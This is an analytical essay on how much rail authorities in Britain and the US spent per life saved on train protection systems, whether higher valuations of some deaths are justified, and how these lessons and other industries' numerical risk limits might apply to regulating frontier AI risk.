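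Automatic Train Protection (ATP) monitors a train's speed continuously and applies the brakes if the train is going too fast for the track or the signals. The American equivalent is Positive Train Control (PTC). Britain also has a simpler device, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which brakes a train that approaches a red or caution signal too fast but doesn't monitor its speed continuously.

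### What train protection costs per life

In the late 1980s British Rail, then the state-owned operator, intended to install ATP on its whole network. Two pilot projects showed that the technology worked but was poor value for money, and in March 1995 the transport minister decided not to go ahead. The railways installed TPWS instead, in 2002 and 2003.

The US Congress made positive train control (PTC) compulsory in 2008, after a crash at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's page *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, the law covers main lines that carry regular passenger trains or the most toxic cargoes. The railroads finished installing the system in December 2020.

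Evans gives the costs and benefits of each system over 20 years. The number of fatality-equivalents, the net cost per fatality-equivalent, and that cost as a multiple of the official value follow from his figures.

| | ATP (Britain) | TPWS (Britain) | PTC (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | £482 million | £550 million | $13.2 billion |
| Deaths and injuries avoided | £25 million | £59 million | $473 million |
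| Damage and disruption avoided | £32 million | £40 million | $201 million |
| Total safety benefit | £57 million | £99 million | $674 million |
| Official value per death | £0.78 million | £1.25 million | $6 million |
| Fatality-equivalents prevented | 32 | 47 | 79 |
| Net cost per fatality-equivalent | £14.1 million | £10.8 million | $165 million |
| Multiple of official value | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Decision | Rejected for the whole network | Installed | Made compulsory |

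A fatality-equivalent is one death, or the number of injuries that officials count as equally bad. British Rail treated ten serious injuries or 200 slight ones as equal to a death. For ATP, dividing the £25 million of avoided casualties by £0.784 million gives about 32 fatality-equivalents. Subtracting the avoided damage from the cost leaves £450 million, or £14.1 million per fatality-equivalent.

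According to Evans, road authorities follow cost-benefit analysis more consistently than railways do. If road schemes had been available at the official value of £1.25 million per life, spending the £510 million net cost of TPWS on them could have prevented about 400 deaths, compared with 47 on the railway.

The three costs per life are not strictly comparable. The ATP analysis discounted future costs and benefits at 8 percent a year, the PTC analysis at 3 percent, and the TPWS analysis not at all. If ATP's costs had all come at the start and its benefits had been spread evenly over 20 years, removing the discounting would lower its cost to about £6.4 million per fatality-equivalent. That is less than the TPWS figure but still eight times the official value. Evans also thinks the 1994 estimate of ATP's cost was too low.

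Railtrack, the private company that took over the tracks, expected TPWS to prevent about 65 percent of the accidents caused by missed red signals for about 20 percent of the cost of ATP, according to Riddington, Beck and Cowie (2004), in *Evaluating train protection systems*. At a fifth of ATP's £482 million, TPWS would have cost £96 million, or about £1.2 million per fatality-equivalent, ignoring inflation. That is slightly less than the official value. Evans's figure of £550 million comes from an analysis he wrote after the railways had installed the system. So although the decision to install TPWS seems to imply a value of £10.8 million per life, this is probably much more than anyone meant to pay.

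Congress, by contrast, knew that PTC's safety benefits were small compared with its cost. Evans quotes the FRA as saying that "Congress has in effect set its own value on PTC". That value, $165 million per fatality-equivalent, is about seven times the $24 million per life that rear-view cameras cost, and the same federal department regulates both cars and trains.

PTC may have benefits besides safety, however. Resor, Smith and Patel, in *Positive Train Control*, report estimates that it would save railroads and their customers $2.2 billion to $3.8 billion a year. If so, PTC is easily worth its cost, because savings of only about $840 million a year would be enough to break even over 20 years at a 3 percent discount rate. But Evans says that these benefits have proved hard to establish, and the railroads did not install PTC nationwide until Congress required them to.

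Riddington and colleagues think the British analyses undervalued ATP because they left out rare catastrophes. The deadliest accident in British Rail's data that ATP could have prevented killed seven people, and British Rail admitted that a crash ten times worse was easy to imagine. Riddington and colleagues therefore simulated 25 years of accidents, 1,000 times over, on the line from Paddington station in London to Didcot. For each year, their model drew a random number of accidents and a random severity for each. The severities came from a record of 480 accidents, of which 400 hurt almost nobody and one was equivalent to 25 or more deaths. In their central case, the benefits of ATP exceeded its costs in 48 percent of the simulations, and the average net benefit was £10.8 million.

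The average is the better guide, because a measure against a disaster with a 1 in 20 chance of happening may be well worth buying even though it will turn out to be unnecessary 95 percent of the time. But simulating catastrophes was only part of the reason ATP looked good. Riddington and colleagues also valued a life at £2.5 million and discounted at 3 percent. With a value of £1 million, a discount rate of 8 percent and more cautious assumptions about traffic and missed signals, ATP lost £6.4 million on average. The study also covered only one line into London, so ATP could have been worth installing there but not everywhere.

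### What the public wants

Higher spending on rail safety would make sense if passengers wanted it. Many people dread a train crash more than a car crash, and train passengers can't prevent a crash. In 1994 British Rail adopted a value of £2 million for preventing a death in accidents that passengers could not control or that put many people at risk. This was 2.8 times the road value and was based on expert judgment, according to *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013).

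Michael Jones-Lee, Graham Loomes and colleagues put the question to the public in three studies. London Underground paid for the first, after a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987. The risk of dying on the Underground is so small that the researchers doubted whether people could say what they would pay to reduce it. Instead, they had about 220 people choose between two programs with the same cost. One would prevent 25 to 30 deaths in small Underground accidents over 25 years, and the other would prevent as many deaths on the roads. Forty-one percent chose the Underground, 15 percent chose the roads, and the rest had no preference.

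People who preferred one program then said how many road deaths the road program would have to prevent for the two to be equally good. On average, they valued an Underground death at 1.51 times a road death, and in 1995 the researchers recommended a 50 percent premium.

The researchers later decided that they had averaged the answers wrongly. Suppose half of the public values a rail death twice as highly as a road death, and the other half does the reverse. The average ratio of rail to road values is 1.25, an apparent premium of 25 percent for rail, but averaging the ratios of road to rail values gives the same premium for roads. The researchers now give whichever death a person values more a score of 1 and the other a fraction, and then compare the average scores. In this example both averages are 0.75, so there is no premium. This method reduces the Underground premium from 51 percent to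 16 percent.

In 1998 they asked 130 people similar questions about the main railways and calculated from the answers that the value of preventing a rail death was 0.83 times that of preventing a road death. The next year, two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove, near Paddington, and 31 people died. The researchers repeated the study with 150 people from the London commuter area, and the ratio was 1.003. Even among people who traveled at least 1,000 miles a year by train, it was only 1.16. Jones-Lee and Spackman suggest that people do dread rail accidents more, but that the very low risk of being in one offsets this.

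In the last study, in 2006, researchers surveyed almost 3,000 people. They assumed that preventing the death of a single passenger who was behaving responsibly was worth the road value, and asked how other rail deaths compared. Preventing a death in a large collision caused by a signal failure was worth 1.18 times as much, and preventing the death of an adult trespasser taking a shortcut was worth 0.41 times as much. The researchers recommended using the road value for everyone who was not to blame, and about 40 percent of it for people who behaved irresponsibly. The rail industry kept one value for everybody because it doubted it could defend the lower value in court.

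None of the three studies found a case for spending more per life to prevent large accidents. In the Underground study, 67 percent of respondents disagreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 20 percent agreed. Some respondents doubted that money could prevent large accidents, since each has its own unpredictable cause, so their answers don't measure only how bad they thought such accidents were.

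Surveys that ask what people would pay for safety can be very unreliable. People should offer more for a larger reduction in risk, but they often offer the same or only slightly more. In a British survey from 1982, more than a third of the people who offered anything gave the same amount for a small and a large reduction in both of the main questions. If someone would pay £50 to cut a risk of death by 2 in 100,000, and also £50 to cut it by 5 in 100,000, the first answer implies a value of £2.5 million per life and the second £1 million. In a survey from 1991, people offered only about 20 percent more to cut the risk of an injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although the larger cut prevents three times as many injuries.

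A few extreme answers can also change the result. Researchers interviewed 167 people for the 1997 study behind the current road value. Under one of their methods of analysis, leaving out two people lowered the average from £2.98 million to £1.26 million.

The rail studies avoided some of these problems by asking people to compare numbers of deaths instead of pricing tiny risks. They could still have missed a real premium of 50 percent, or perhaps more, but they are unlikely to have missed a public wish to pay nine or 18 times as much. Winslott Hiselius (2003) reviewed a wider range of research in *The Value of Road and Railway Safety* and found that different values for road and rail may be justified in theory, but that the evidence does not support a rail value many times larger.

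Officials gradually accepted this. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then Britain's rail safety regulator, had used a value of £2.65 million per death when it appraised TPWS. By 2002 it no longer encouraged a higher value for rail than for roads, according to Hansard (2002), the parliamentary record. The rail industry adopted the road value for all accidents in 2003.

### Preventable accidents and blame

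People who run railways have traditionally argued that all preventable accidents should be prevented. As Evans sets out the argument, if a device can eliminate a known risk, the railway should install it, regardless of its cost or how many lives it would save. The NTSB, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used similar language about PTC. It called for PTC for more than 50 years and counted 154 accidents that the system could have prevented. That is about three a year, but one would also need to know how many people died to judge whether PTC is worth $13 billion.

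Nobody applies this principle to roads. A speed limit of 20 miles an hour on highways would prevent many deaths, but drivers would not accept it. One or a few organizations control a railway's track, signals and trains, and the passengers who die in a collision have done nothing wrong. After a crash, the public can therefore blame whoever decided against the device that would have prevented it.

The 1995 decision against ATP could have been right, even though the Ladbroke Grove crash later made it look like a serious mistake. Officials had decided that ATP cost too much for the deaths it would prevent, and the analysis behind that decision allowed for further crashes. Evans's figures imply that ATP would have prevented roughly three fatality-equivalents a year, which is consistent with a crash like Ladbroke Grove, which killed 31 people, about once a decade.

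The public inquiry after the crash recommended installing a more advanced form of ATP on the main high-speed lines, and set out a timetable for doing so. An industry report in 2002 estimated that such an accelerated program would cost £75 million per life saved. The figure was this high because TPWS would already prevent many of the accidents. The report also argued that the timetable would cause more deaths overall by pushing passengers onto the roads, and the government agreed not to follow the timetable. Evans and a colleague later found that paying for a similar system through higher fares would change overall safety only slightly.

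Blame also helps explain why railways spend so much on preventing collisions, which cause few of the deaths. In Britain between 2000 and 2009, collisions and derailments accounted for 8 percent of accidental railway deaths, excluding trespassers. Level crossings, where roads or footpaths cross the track, accounted for 39 percent. In the United States, the figures were 3 percent and 89 percent.

Aviation resembles rail in these respects. Evans names it as another industry in which people argue that every preventable accident should be prevented. Riddington and colleagues say that the implicit value of a life is extremely high on an airplane compared with a motorway, though they don't give a figure. Aviation regulators also set numerical limits on risk.

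### Gross disproportion

British law gives railways another reason to spend more than the official value, because the 1974 Health and Safety at Work Act requires them to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The main interpretation of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about the death of a coal miner. Lord Asquith said that the employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and must act unless these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

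Evans thinks the "gross disproportion" test was sensible in 1949, when the only available figures for the cost of a death were compensation payments. The miner's widow received £984, or about £27,000 in 2009 prices. The official value of preventing a death in 2009 was £1.59 million, about 60 times as much. That value already reflects what people would pay for safety, so an employer who has to spend several times more is buying more safety than people want. Jones-Lee and Spackman also want to drop the word "gross", citing a 1954 House of Lords judgment in which the test was only whether the precautions were disproportionate. Evans reports the rail regulator's reply that Parliament would have used different words in 1974 if it had wanted a different test. That may be right about the law, but it doesn't address the economic objection.

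Nobody has settled how far costs must exceed benefits to be grossly disproportionate. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025), a review by the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which now regulates rail safety, cites a rule of thumb that HSE gave to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and up to ten times for high risks to the public. With the 2024 rail value of £2.467 million per death, those factors give £7.4 million, £4.9 million and £24.7 million per life. ORR supports a larger factor where one event could kill many people, even though the three studies found no public wish for this.

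The legal test of gross disproportion can't explain most of the spending on train protection. A factor of ten would justify TPWS but not ATP, and HSE advised that installing ATP on the whole network was not reasonably practicable. The courts never had to decide about TPWS, because Parliament passed regulations that made it compulsory. The test does not apply in the United States, which accepted a far higher cost per life.

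In its March 2025 review, ORR found that rail companies applied the test inconsistently. About half the companies it asked could give an example of a cost-benefit analysis behind a safety decision. Transport for London and ScotRail typically treated a cost of more than three times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, but few other operators had a usual ratio. Network Rail, which owns most of the track, had a well-developed method for level crossings. But after ORR ordered it in 2019 to protect track workers better, it drew up its plans without assessing their costs and benefits. ORR also found that protecting companies' reputations often seemed to be "a key driver" of safety decisions, and that companies were more willing to accept high costs where an accident could kill many people.

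A year later, *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (Godfrey and Hines, 2026), a letter from ORR to the industry, reported that Network Rail had introduced a standard tool for these calculations and used it on recommendations that followed three accidents. Network Rail agreed to manage vegetation near the track better because the safety benefit outweighed the cost. But railways can still refuse a safety measure after a crash, and Network Rail decided that changing existing TPWS equipment was not reasonably practicable.

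The nuclear industry has similar trouble with the test. The British government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) said in its interim report that the way companies and regulators interpret "reasonably practicable" encourages risk aversion and adds cost and delay. In November 2025 the government published nine principles for applying ALARP and a related environmental test, according to *Unlocking the future* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

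### Who pays

The people who demand rail safety measures often don't pay for them. TPWS had wide support from passengers and the industry, but Evans thinks most of its cost probably fell on taxpayers through subsidies. In the year to March 2024, government funding still supplied £12.5 billion, just under half of the British railway's income. The largest US railroads spent more than $11 billion on PTC, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Railroads Successfully Implement Positive Train Control Technology Two Days Before Extended Deadline*, so Congress did not have to fund that spending from the federal budget.

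British Rail was more reluctant when the cost of automatic train protection (ATP) threatened its own budget. It postponed installing ATP as the government prepared to privatize it, and told the chief railway inspector that its "tight financial situation" was part of the reason. By contrast, people who want a safer car usually have to buy it themselves.

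## Can it be rational to value lives differently from one hazard to another?

The public doesn't seem to want railways to spend nine or 18 times as much per life as roads do, but there could still be good reasons for valuing lives differently, on railways or elsewhere. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff, in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, calls the usual case against unequal values the "irrationality argument". It has three premises:

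1. Money for safety is limited, and it can move from one program to another.
2. One death is as bad as another.
3. If one program can save an additional life for less than another can, moving money to the cheaper program saves more lives at no extra cost.

It follows that money should keep moving until an additional life costs the same to save everywhere. Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on railway safety and $100 million on road safety, and starts moving money from railways to roads:

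| Money moved | More deaths on railways | Fewer deaths on roads | Lives saved overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $20 million | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Second $20 million | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Third $20 million | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Each transfer does less good than the one before, because the government makes the cheapest road improvements first and gives up the least useful railway improvements first. After two transfers, the same $200 million saves 12 more people a year. The third transfer saves no additional lives, because saving a life now costs $5 million on both the roads and the railways.

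People can accept this argument without putting a price on life. In *Pricing the Priceless*, Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002) argue that even a small risk of death can't have a price, because one-millionth of an infinite value is still infinite. Taken literally, this would make saving one person as good as saving ten, since both would have infinite value. People who call life priceless usually mean that money shouldn't stand in the way of saving people, and they have as much reason as anyone to want the 12 additional lives saved.

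### Can the money move?

The first premise is often false. Wolff points out that a safety regulator can't tell firms to stop spending on safety and give the money to the health service. A firm can only trade safety against its prices, profits and the quality of what it sells. It may also spend more than the law requires because it can't risk a reputation for being less safe than its competitors. If Congress had not made American railroads install positive train control, the $11 billion they spent would have gone to their shareholders, their customers or other railway projects, and little would have gone to guard rails on highways.

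A legislature has more freedom than a regulator or a firm. It could drop a $20 million requirement on railways and adopt a $20 million requirement for better headlights. No money would pass from the railways to the carmakers, but in the example above nine more people would live. Car buyers would pay more and railway customers less, which some people might consider unfair. If the legislature only drops the railway requirement, $20 million is saved and one more person dies. That could still be the right decision if passengers would rather have the money, but the legislature couldn't defend it by pointing to lives saved elsewhere.

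People can also switch from one hazard to another, even when money can't be moved between them. After a derailment at Hatfield, north of London, killed four people in 2000, the rail industry imposed speed restrictions across the network while it checked the track. Trains became so unreliable that many passengers drove instead. Wolff cites an unattributed estimate that this caused as many as five more road deaths in the first month.

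### The same person on Monday and Tuesday

The second premise, that one death is as bad as another, is more controversial. One way to test it is to imagine a woman who takes the train to work on Monday and drives on Tuesday. Britain's train protection system (TPWS) cost £10.8 million per life saved, when the official value of preventing a road death was £1.25 million. At those prices, the country spends £10.80 to spare her a one in a million chance of death on Monday, but only £1.25 to spare her the same chance on Tuesday. Spending Monday's £10.80 on Tuesday's journey instead could spare her a risk more than eight times as large.

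She has the same age, income and family on both days, and she benefits from both journeys, so none of these can justify the difference. Only something about the accident itself, such as how she would die or who would cause it, could make Monday's risk more important to remove. The test is less useful for a chemical plant, where one person bears the risk and another profits.

### Choice and control

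In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr suggested that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. If lives were worth 1,000 times as much when people had no choice about the risk, this could justify even the largest differences in spending that governments have adopted from one hazard to another.

Starr's data don't support his claim that, for the same benefit, voluntary risks are about 1,000 times higher than involuntary ones. He estimated the risks and benefits of several activities and drew one curve through the voluntary ones and another through the involuntary ones. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) fitted new curves to his data, which had only four involuntary points: cars, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so the position of that point was arbitrary. Without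 it, the voluntary and involuntary curves crossed, so the data contain no fixed ratio between the two kinds of risk. Starr had also valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, but another equally reasonable method gave at most about $100.

Otway and Cohen note that Starr properly qualified his results but that other people relied on them too heavily. Better data would not have solved the main problem, which is that the risk people currently accept isn't the most they would accept. Airline passengers who face a one in a million risk might also accept one in 100,000, but nobody finds this out if airlines can cheaply provide the lower risk. Starr also classified driving as involuntary, whereas people who defend higher spending on trains usually treat driving as the voluntary alternative.

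Heinzerling and Ackerman make a better case for taking choice into account. They compare a day of skiing, a day of construction work, and drinking about 20 liters of water with as much arsenic as US law used to allow. Each carries a risk of death just under one in a million. Nobody has to ski. Construction workers have some choice, but many need the money and know little about the dangers. The people who drink the water never agreed to the arsenic, so Heinzerling and Ackerman would protect them first.

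People who favor stricter rules for arsenic in drinking water than for skiing are probably right, but mostly for reasons that don't require a higher value per life. Skiers can buy helmets or choose easier slopes, while a household can't easily remove arsenic from its water, so a government can often do more good by acting on the water. Closing the steepest slopes would also take away what many skiers came for, which counts against closing them. The water rule may therefore be much better even if the lives have the same value.

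In *Bad Deaths*, Sunstein (1997) accepts that people will pay more to avoid deaths they see as involuntary or uncontrollable, but he thinks this partly reflects confusion. Few causes of death are entirely beyond anyone's control, so what matters is usually how difficult or expensive they are to avoid. The woman in the example chose both of her journeys, and her control is limited on each, since she can't brake the train on Monday or steer the truck coming toward her on Tuesday. People also tend to overestimate how much control they have. Winslott Hiselius cites the psychologist Ellen Langer, who found that people felt more optimistic about a lottery ticket if they had picked it themselves.

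### Dread, suffering and fear

Paul Slovic and other psychologists asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how much they dreaded them and how well they understood them. In a 1980 study of 90 hazards, dread was the most important factor. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted it reduced and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. But Winslott Hiselius reports warnings from several researchers that such ratings can't determine how much more to spend. The ratings also do little to justify spending more to save a life on the railways than on the roads, because people in a similar 1978 study dreaded cars more than trains.

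*Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007) describes a study, done for the British safety regulator HSE, of how much people dread different causes of death. Researchers gave 78 people pairs of risks without naming the causes. Participants chose which risk they would rather see rise by, for example, 10 in 50 million, then said how large that increase would have to be before they would prefer an increase in the other risk. Later they answered the same questions knowing the causes, and the change in their answers showed how much they dreaded each one. They clearly dreaded murder, train accidents, drowning and fires in public places, but hardly dreaded pedestrian accidents.

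However, the results also fitted Jones-Lee and Spackman's explanation that the very low risk of a train accident roughly cancels out the dread. Chilton and colleagues therefore recommended using the road value for every cause in that part of the study. That recommendation may be slightly hasty. An additional risk of 10 in 50 million raises a person's total chance of dying by practically the same amount whatever the cause, so the canceling may partly reflect people's difficulty with small numbers. If so, there could be a modest premium for rail even where surveys find none.

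All of those deaths were quick. Cancer often kills after months or years of illness, and the illness is bad whether or not anyone dreads it in advance. Sunstein counts unusual pain and suffering among the few good reasons for giving a death special attention. In its 2001 guidance, which Wolff quotes, HSE valued preventing a cancer death at twice the figure for a road death. Doubling seems reasonable, as long as analysts don't also count avoiding the illness as a separate benefit.

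Fear can do harm even if the feared accident never happens. Wolff mentions a survey in which about 1,000 people guessed how many passengers die in British railway accidents each year. With extreme answers excluded, the average guess was 99, while the true figure was about six. Wolff doubts that better information would solve the problem, because public information campaigns are expensive and people distrust almost everyone who might run one. He thinks the cheapest way to reassure people could be to spend huge sums on nearly useless safety devices.

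Relief from fear could justify a very high cost per life saved. If ten million passengers would each pay £5 to stop worrying about train crashes, a device that reassured them all would be worth £50 million, even without counting the deaths it prevented. If it also prevented half a death, the cost per life saved could reach £100 million and the device would still be worth buying. But only measures that people have heard of and trust can provide this relief, so the £50 million would not count towards the value of a device under the track that few passengers know about.

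Fear also distorts the surveys that might measure a premium. Zeckhauser and Sunstein argue that people concentrate on the bad outcome and neglect its probability, so they may pay nearly the same to eliminate two fearsome risks even when one is 20 times as likely as the other. The value per life calculated from their answers then depends heavily on which risk the researchers ask about, as it did in the British surveys where people offered the same amount for small and large cuts in risk. Reason's *Fear Factor* reports that students in one of Zeckhauser and Sunstein's experiments would pay four times as much to avoid a one in a million risk after hearing an emotional story about cancer. Learning from the story how much cancer patients suffer could explain some of the increase, but probably not most of it.

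### Risks that some people impose on others

The efficiency argument depends only on the total number of deaths, not on who bears the risk and who benefits. Suppose a factory owner makes a large profit while the neighbors face a small chance of being poisoned. A government that moves its effort from the factory to a cheaper vaccination program may save more people, but the neighbors can reasonably complain that they are still in danger for the owner's profit, and that the vaccines go to people the owner has not wronged.

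In *What is the value of preventing a fatality?*, Wolff cites a British task force's estimate that each year there is a 1 in 250,000 chance of an asteroid hitting the Earth and killing 1.5 billion people, an average of 6,000 deaths a year. The legal scholar Richard Posner calculated that at $2 million per life, it would be worth spending $12 billion a year to prevent the collision. The US government was spending $3.9 million a year on tracking large objects in space, less than $1,000 per expected death. Wolff then imagines a powerful new form of nuclear energy with the same chance of killing the same number of people, and doubts that the public would be as calm about it as about the asteroid. He suggests this is because nobody has to build the power station, and its profits could pay for making it safer.

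Both reasons matter, but neither requires valuing victims of a nuclear accident more highly than victims of an asteroid. Suppose that stopping asteroids would cost $50 billion a year, while the new power station is worth only $5 billion a year more than the next best source of energy. At $2 million per life, eliminating either risk is worth $12 billion a year, so it makes sense to accept the asteroid risk and not build the power station. The power station's profits are a good reason to make its owner pay for safety, and they make it less likely that the money would otherwise have gone to a cheaper way of saving lives.

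The unfairness to the neighbors remains. Sunstein accepts an unfair distribution of risk as another good reason for special attention, and surveys suggest that the public agrees to some extent. Winslott Hiselius describes a study by George Van Houtven, who asked people to choose between programs that cost the same and reduced other people's risks. For the same number of lives saved, respondents preferred to help small groups at high risk over large groups at lower risk. Each tenfold increase in a group's initial risk doubled the value respondents placed on preventing a death.

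Doubling the value per life can still leave such people in danger if protecting them is expensive enough. A fixed limit on individual risk protects them more reliably, and making the owner compensate the neighbors in advance gives them a share of the benefit.

The idea that imposed risks deserve more spending also doesn't explain why more is spent to prevent a death on the railways than on the roads. Train passengers benefit from the trains that might kill them, while a pedestrian killed by a car may have gained nothing from the driver's trip. By that reasoning, much of the extra spending should go to the roads.

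### Blame and responsibility

Most risk analysis starts with the harm and its probability, and Wolff wants to add the cause. People can die in a house fire because a rat chewed through a wire, because an electrician was careless, or because someone set the house alight. The deaths are equally terrible, but a society might choose to deal with arson first even if checking wires would save more people. Wolff thinks many countries already do something like this, since the money they spend deterring murder and terrorism would be hard to justify at £1 million per life.

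Wolff suggests that the public may want to stop malicious people first because of moral outrage or because nobody can predict what an arsonist will do next. The second explanation concerns uncertainty about the number of deaths. If catching an arsonist might prevent one fire or 50, an analyst should try to estimate the average and doesn't need to place a higher value on the life of someone killed by arson. Punishing arsonists also brings justice and makes people feel secure, which are separate benefits. Wolff takes no position on whether outrage should affect spending. He aims to describe what people care about before anyone decides what ought to count.

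Responsibility can also depend on who is spending the money. Parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, and Wolff argues that a railway can likewise owe more to its passengers than to adults who trespass on the track. The railway could place a higher value on reducing passengers' risk without implying that their lives matter more. This defense is reasonable for a railway company that spends its own money, but weaker for a government, which has a duty to protect the same people from different hazards.

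The public seems to care more about whether victims were to blame than about the type of transport. In another part of the research for HSE, people gave clear priority to preventing rail deaths over deaths of car drivers, but the questions had described the drivers as mainly to blame for their accidents. Chilton and colleagues used the answers to predict that a rail death would count only 1.16 times as much as the death of a car user who was not to blame.

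A railway manager or a minister may also want to avoid personal blame. Wolff says spending heavily to protect a reputation is rational for someone with that aim. But passengers and taxpayers don't share the aim, and they pay for most of the protection.

### Age and income

Younger victims lose more years of life, and people surveyed by Chilton and colleagues gave special priority to victims under 40. If a typical crash victim loses 40 years of life and a typical cancer victim loses 15, counting years makes the crash death about 2.7 times as bad. American regulation shows the opposite pattern, with rules on cancer costing much more per life saved than rules on accidents.

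Richer people will pay more for safety, so a survey of airline passengers would probably give a higher value than a survey of bus passengers. Governments usually avoid this difference by using one average value for everyone. Wolff thinks that averaging is fair when progressive taxes fund the safety measures. When fares fund them, an average value forces poor passengers to buy more safety than they would choose, and he suspects that some of them respond by occasionally dodging the fare. A government could therefore have a reason to require less safety on a bus that mostly poor people pay for, but it would have to be willing to defend that decision to the passengers.

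### How large can the difference be?

Even where a higher value is justified, the next question is how much higher. These are the figures that researchers have measured or officials have adopted:

| Comparison | Ratio of values | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Death from cancer and death on the road | 2 | HSE guidance, quoted by Wolff |
| Deaths from eight hazards, including car accidents and unsafe cribs | Up to about 2 | Mendeloff and Kaplan, in Winslott Hiselius |
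| Group in danger and group in a tenth as much danger | 2 | Van Houtven, in Winslott Hiselius |
| Rail passenger and car user who is not to blame | 1.16 | Chilton and colleagues |
| Rail and road deaths in Sweden | 1.02 to 1.03 | Bäckman, in Winslott Hiselius |

Larger ratios exist, but they don't always favor the hazards that get the most money. In one study that Winslott Hiselius describes, people would pay seven times as much to reduce deaths from car accidents as they would for deaths in commercial aviation, and five times as much as they would for deaths from hazardous chemical waste.

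One might object that surveys treat people only as consumers. Heinzerling and Ackerman recall that the philosopher Mark Sagoff's students opposed a ski resort in a wilderness but said they would ski there if somebody built it. What they would pay for a ski pass showed their preferences as customers but not their views as citizens. Similarly, someone might pay little for their own protection from a polluter but still want the government to protect everyone.

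But researchers have also asked people to judge as citizens, and the differences stay small. Winslott Hiselius reports a study by Uma Subramanian and Maureen Cropper, who had people choose between environmental programs, such as controls on factory pollution, and public health programs, such as cancer screening and airbags. The programs saved different numbers of lives. Most people were unwilling to give up many more lives in one program than they would save in the other. Dread, control, blame and fairness could all have affected their answers, so the study is better evidence of the combined effect of these factors than multiplying a separate premium for each, because the premiums may overlap.

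Costs per life in the famous tables of regulations differ by factors of thousands or more. Among adopted rules, those for cancer typically cost about 20 times as much per life as those for accidents, after correcting for Morrall's high discount rate. Doubling the value per life for cancer cuts that gap to tenfold. If the people at risk of cancer also face ten times as much danger as the people at risk of accidents, Van Houtven's result could justify another doubling, which leaves a factor of five. So good reasons might account for a substantial part of the gap for some workplace carcinogens. They account for almost none of the spending on positive train control, which cost 27 times the official value per life, or 23 times after dividing by 1.16.

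### What this means for AI

A catastrophe caused by frontier AI would have several features that people give as reasons for spending more. Suppose a terrorist uses a model to design a pathogen. The victims didn't consent to the risk and could do little to avoid it, and some may never have used the model. The company that released the model made money from it. Many people would find such an attack frightening, and they would blame both the terrorist and the company.

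It's hard to justify a large premium for deaths in an epidemic. Judging by the surveys, lack of consent and control probably justifies at most doubling the value of a life. A fast epidemic would usually cause less prolonged suffering than cancer. Van Houtven's premium applies to small groups in unusual danger, whereas an epidemic would threaten nearly everyone. Doubling the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per life gives $28.4 million, and even multiplying it by ten, which nothing in these studies supports, gives $142 million.

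The estimate of the risk can easily matter more than whether regulators double the value they place on a life. Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people by 1 in 100,000. It prevents ten expected deaths a year, a benefit worth $142 million at the standard value per life and $284 million at double that value. If the safeguard actually cuts the chance by 1 in 10,000, the benefit is worth $1.42 billion at the standard value.

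Easing public fear of AI could count as a separate benefit, as it could for trains, but only for measures that reassure people. A well-publicized limit that does little to reduce risk might calm the public more than an effective safeguard that a company keeps secret from attackers. A regulator who counts relief from fear should therefore value it separately from the deaths avoided.

Developers profit from AI, so it is fair to make them pay for safeguards, and that money would probably not have gone to vaccines or road barriers otherwise. But a risk limit can still lead to deaths if it delays a model that would have helped to find a new treatment, because patients die in the meantime.

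## What limits do other dangerous industries set, and do many deaths at once count for more?

Aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight and shipping all have numerical limits on how likely their accidents may be, and several proposals for AI borrow from them. The best-known limits use different units:

| Activity | Limit | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner design, US | 1 in 1 billion | Each catastrophic failure condition, per flight-hour |
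| Nuclear power, Britain | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million | Death of one member of the public, per year |
| Nuclear power, US | 0.1 percent of the risk from other accidents | Death of one person living near the plant, per year |
| Nuclear reactors, US | 1 in 10,000 for core damage, 1 in 1 million for a large release of radioactivity | One reactor, per year |
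| Rocket launches, US | 1 in 1 million | Death or serious injury of one member of the public, per launch |
| Crewed missions, NASA | 1 in 270 | Death of the crew, per mission |

Koessler and colleagues give the aviation and British figures. In aviation, a failure condition is the result of one or more faults, such as the loss of all flight controls, and it is catastrophic if it would probably destroy the aircraft. *Affirmative safety* (2024) describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's adoption of the 0.1 percent goal in the 1980s, and *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, gives the commission's limits for each reactor. The launch limit comes from the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for commercial rockets. NASA's figure appears in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk engineer for the Machine Intelligence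 Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI.

### Putting the limits on one scale

Limits set per flight-hour, per launch and per year cover different amounts of exposure, so they are hard to compare directly. One way to compare them is to work out the yearly chance of death each allows for one person.

At the limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour, a passenger who flies 100 hours a year faces a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million from any one failure condition. When aviation regulators chose this limit, they assumed about 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft, so it allows this passenger a total yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. That is ten times stricter than the British limit of 1 in 10,000, although "one in a billion" makes it sound 100,000 times stricter.

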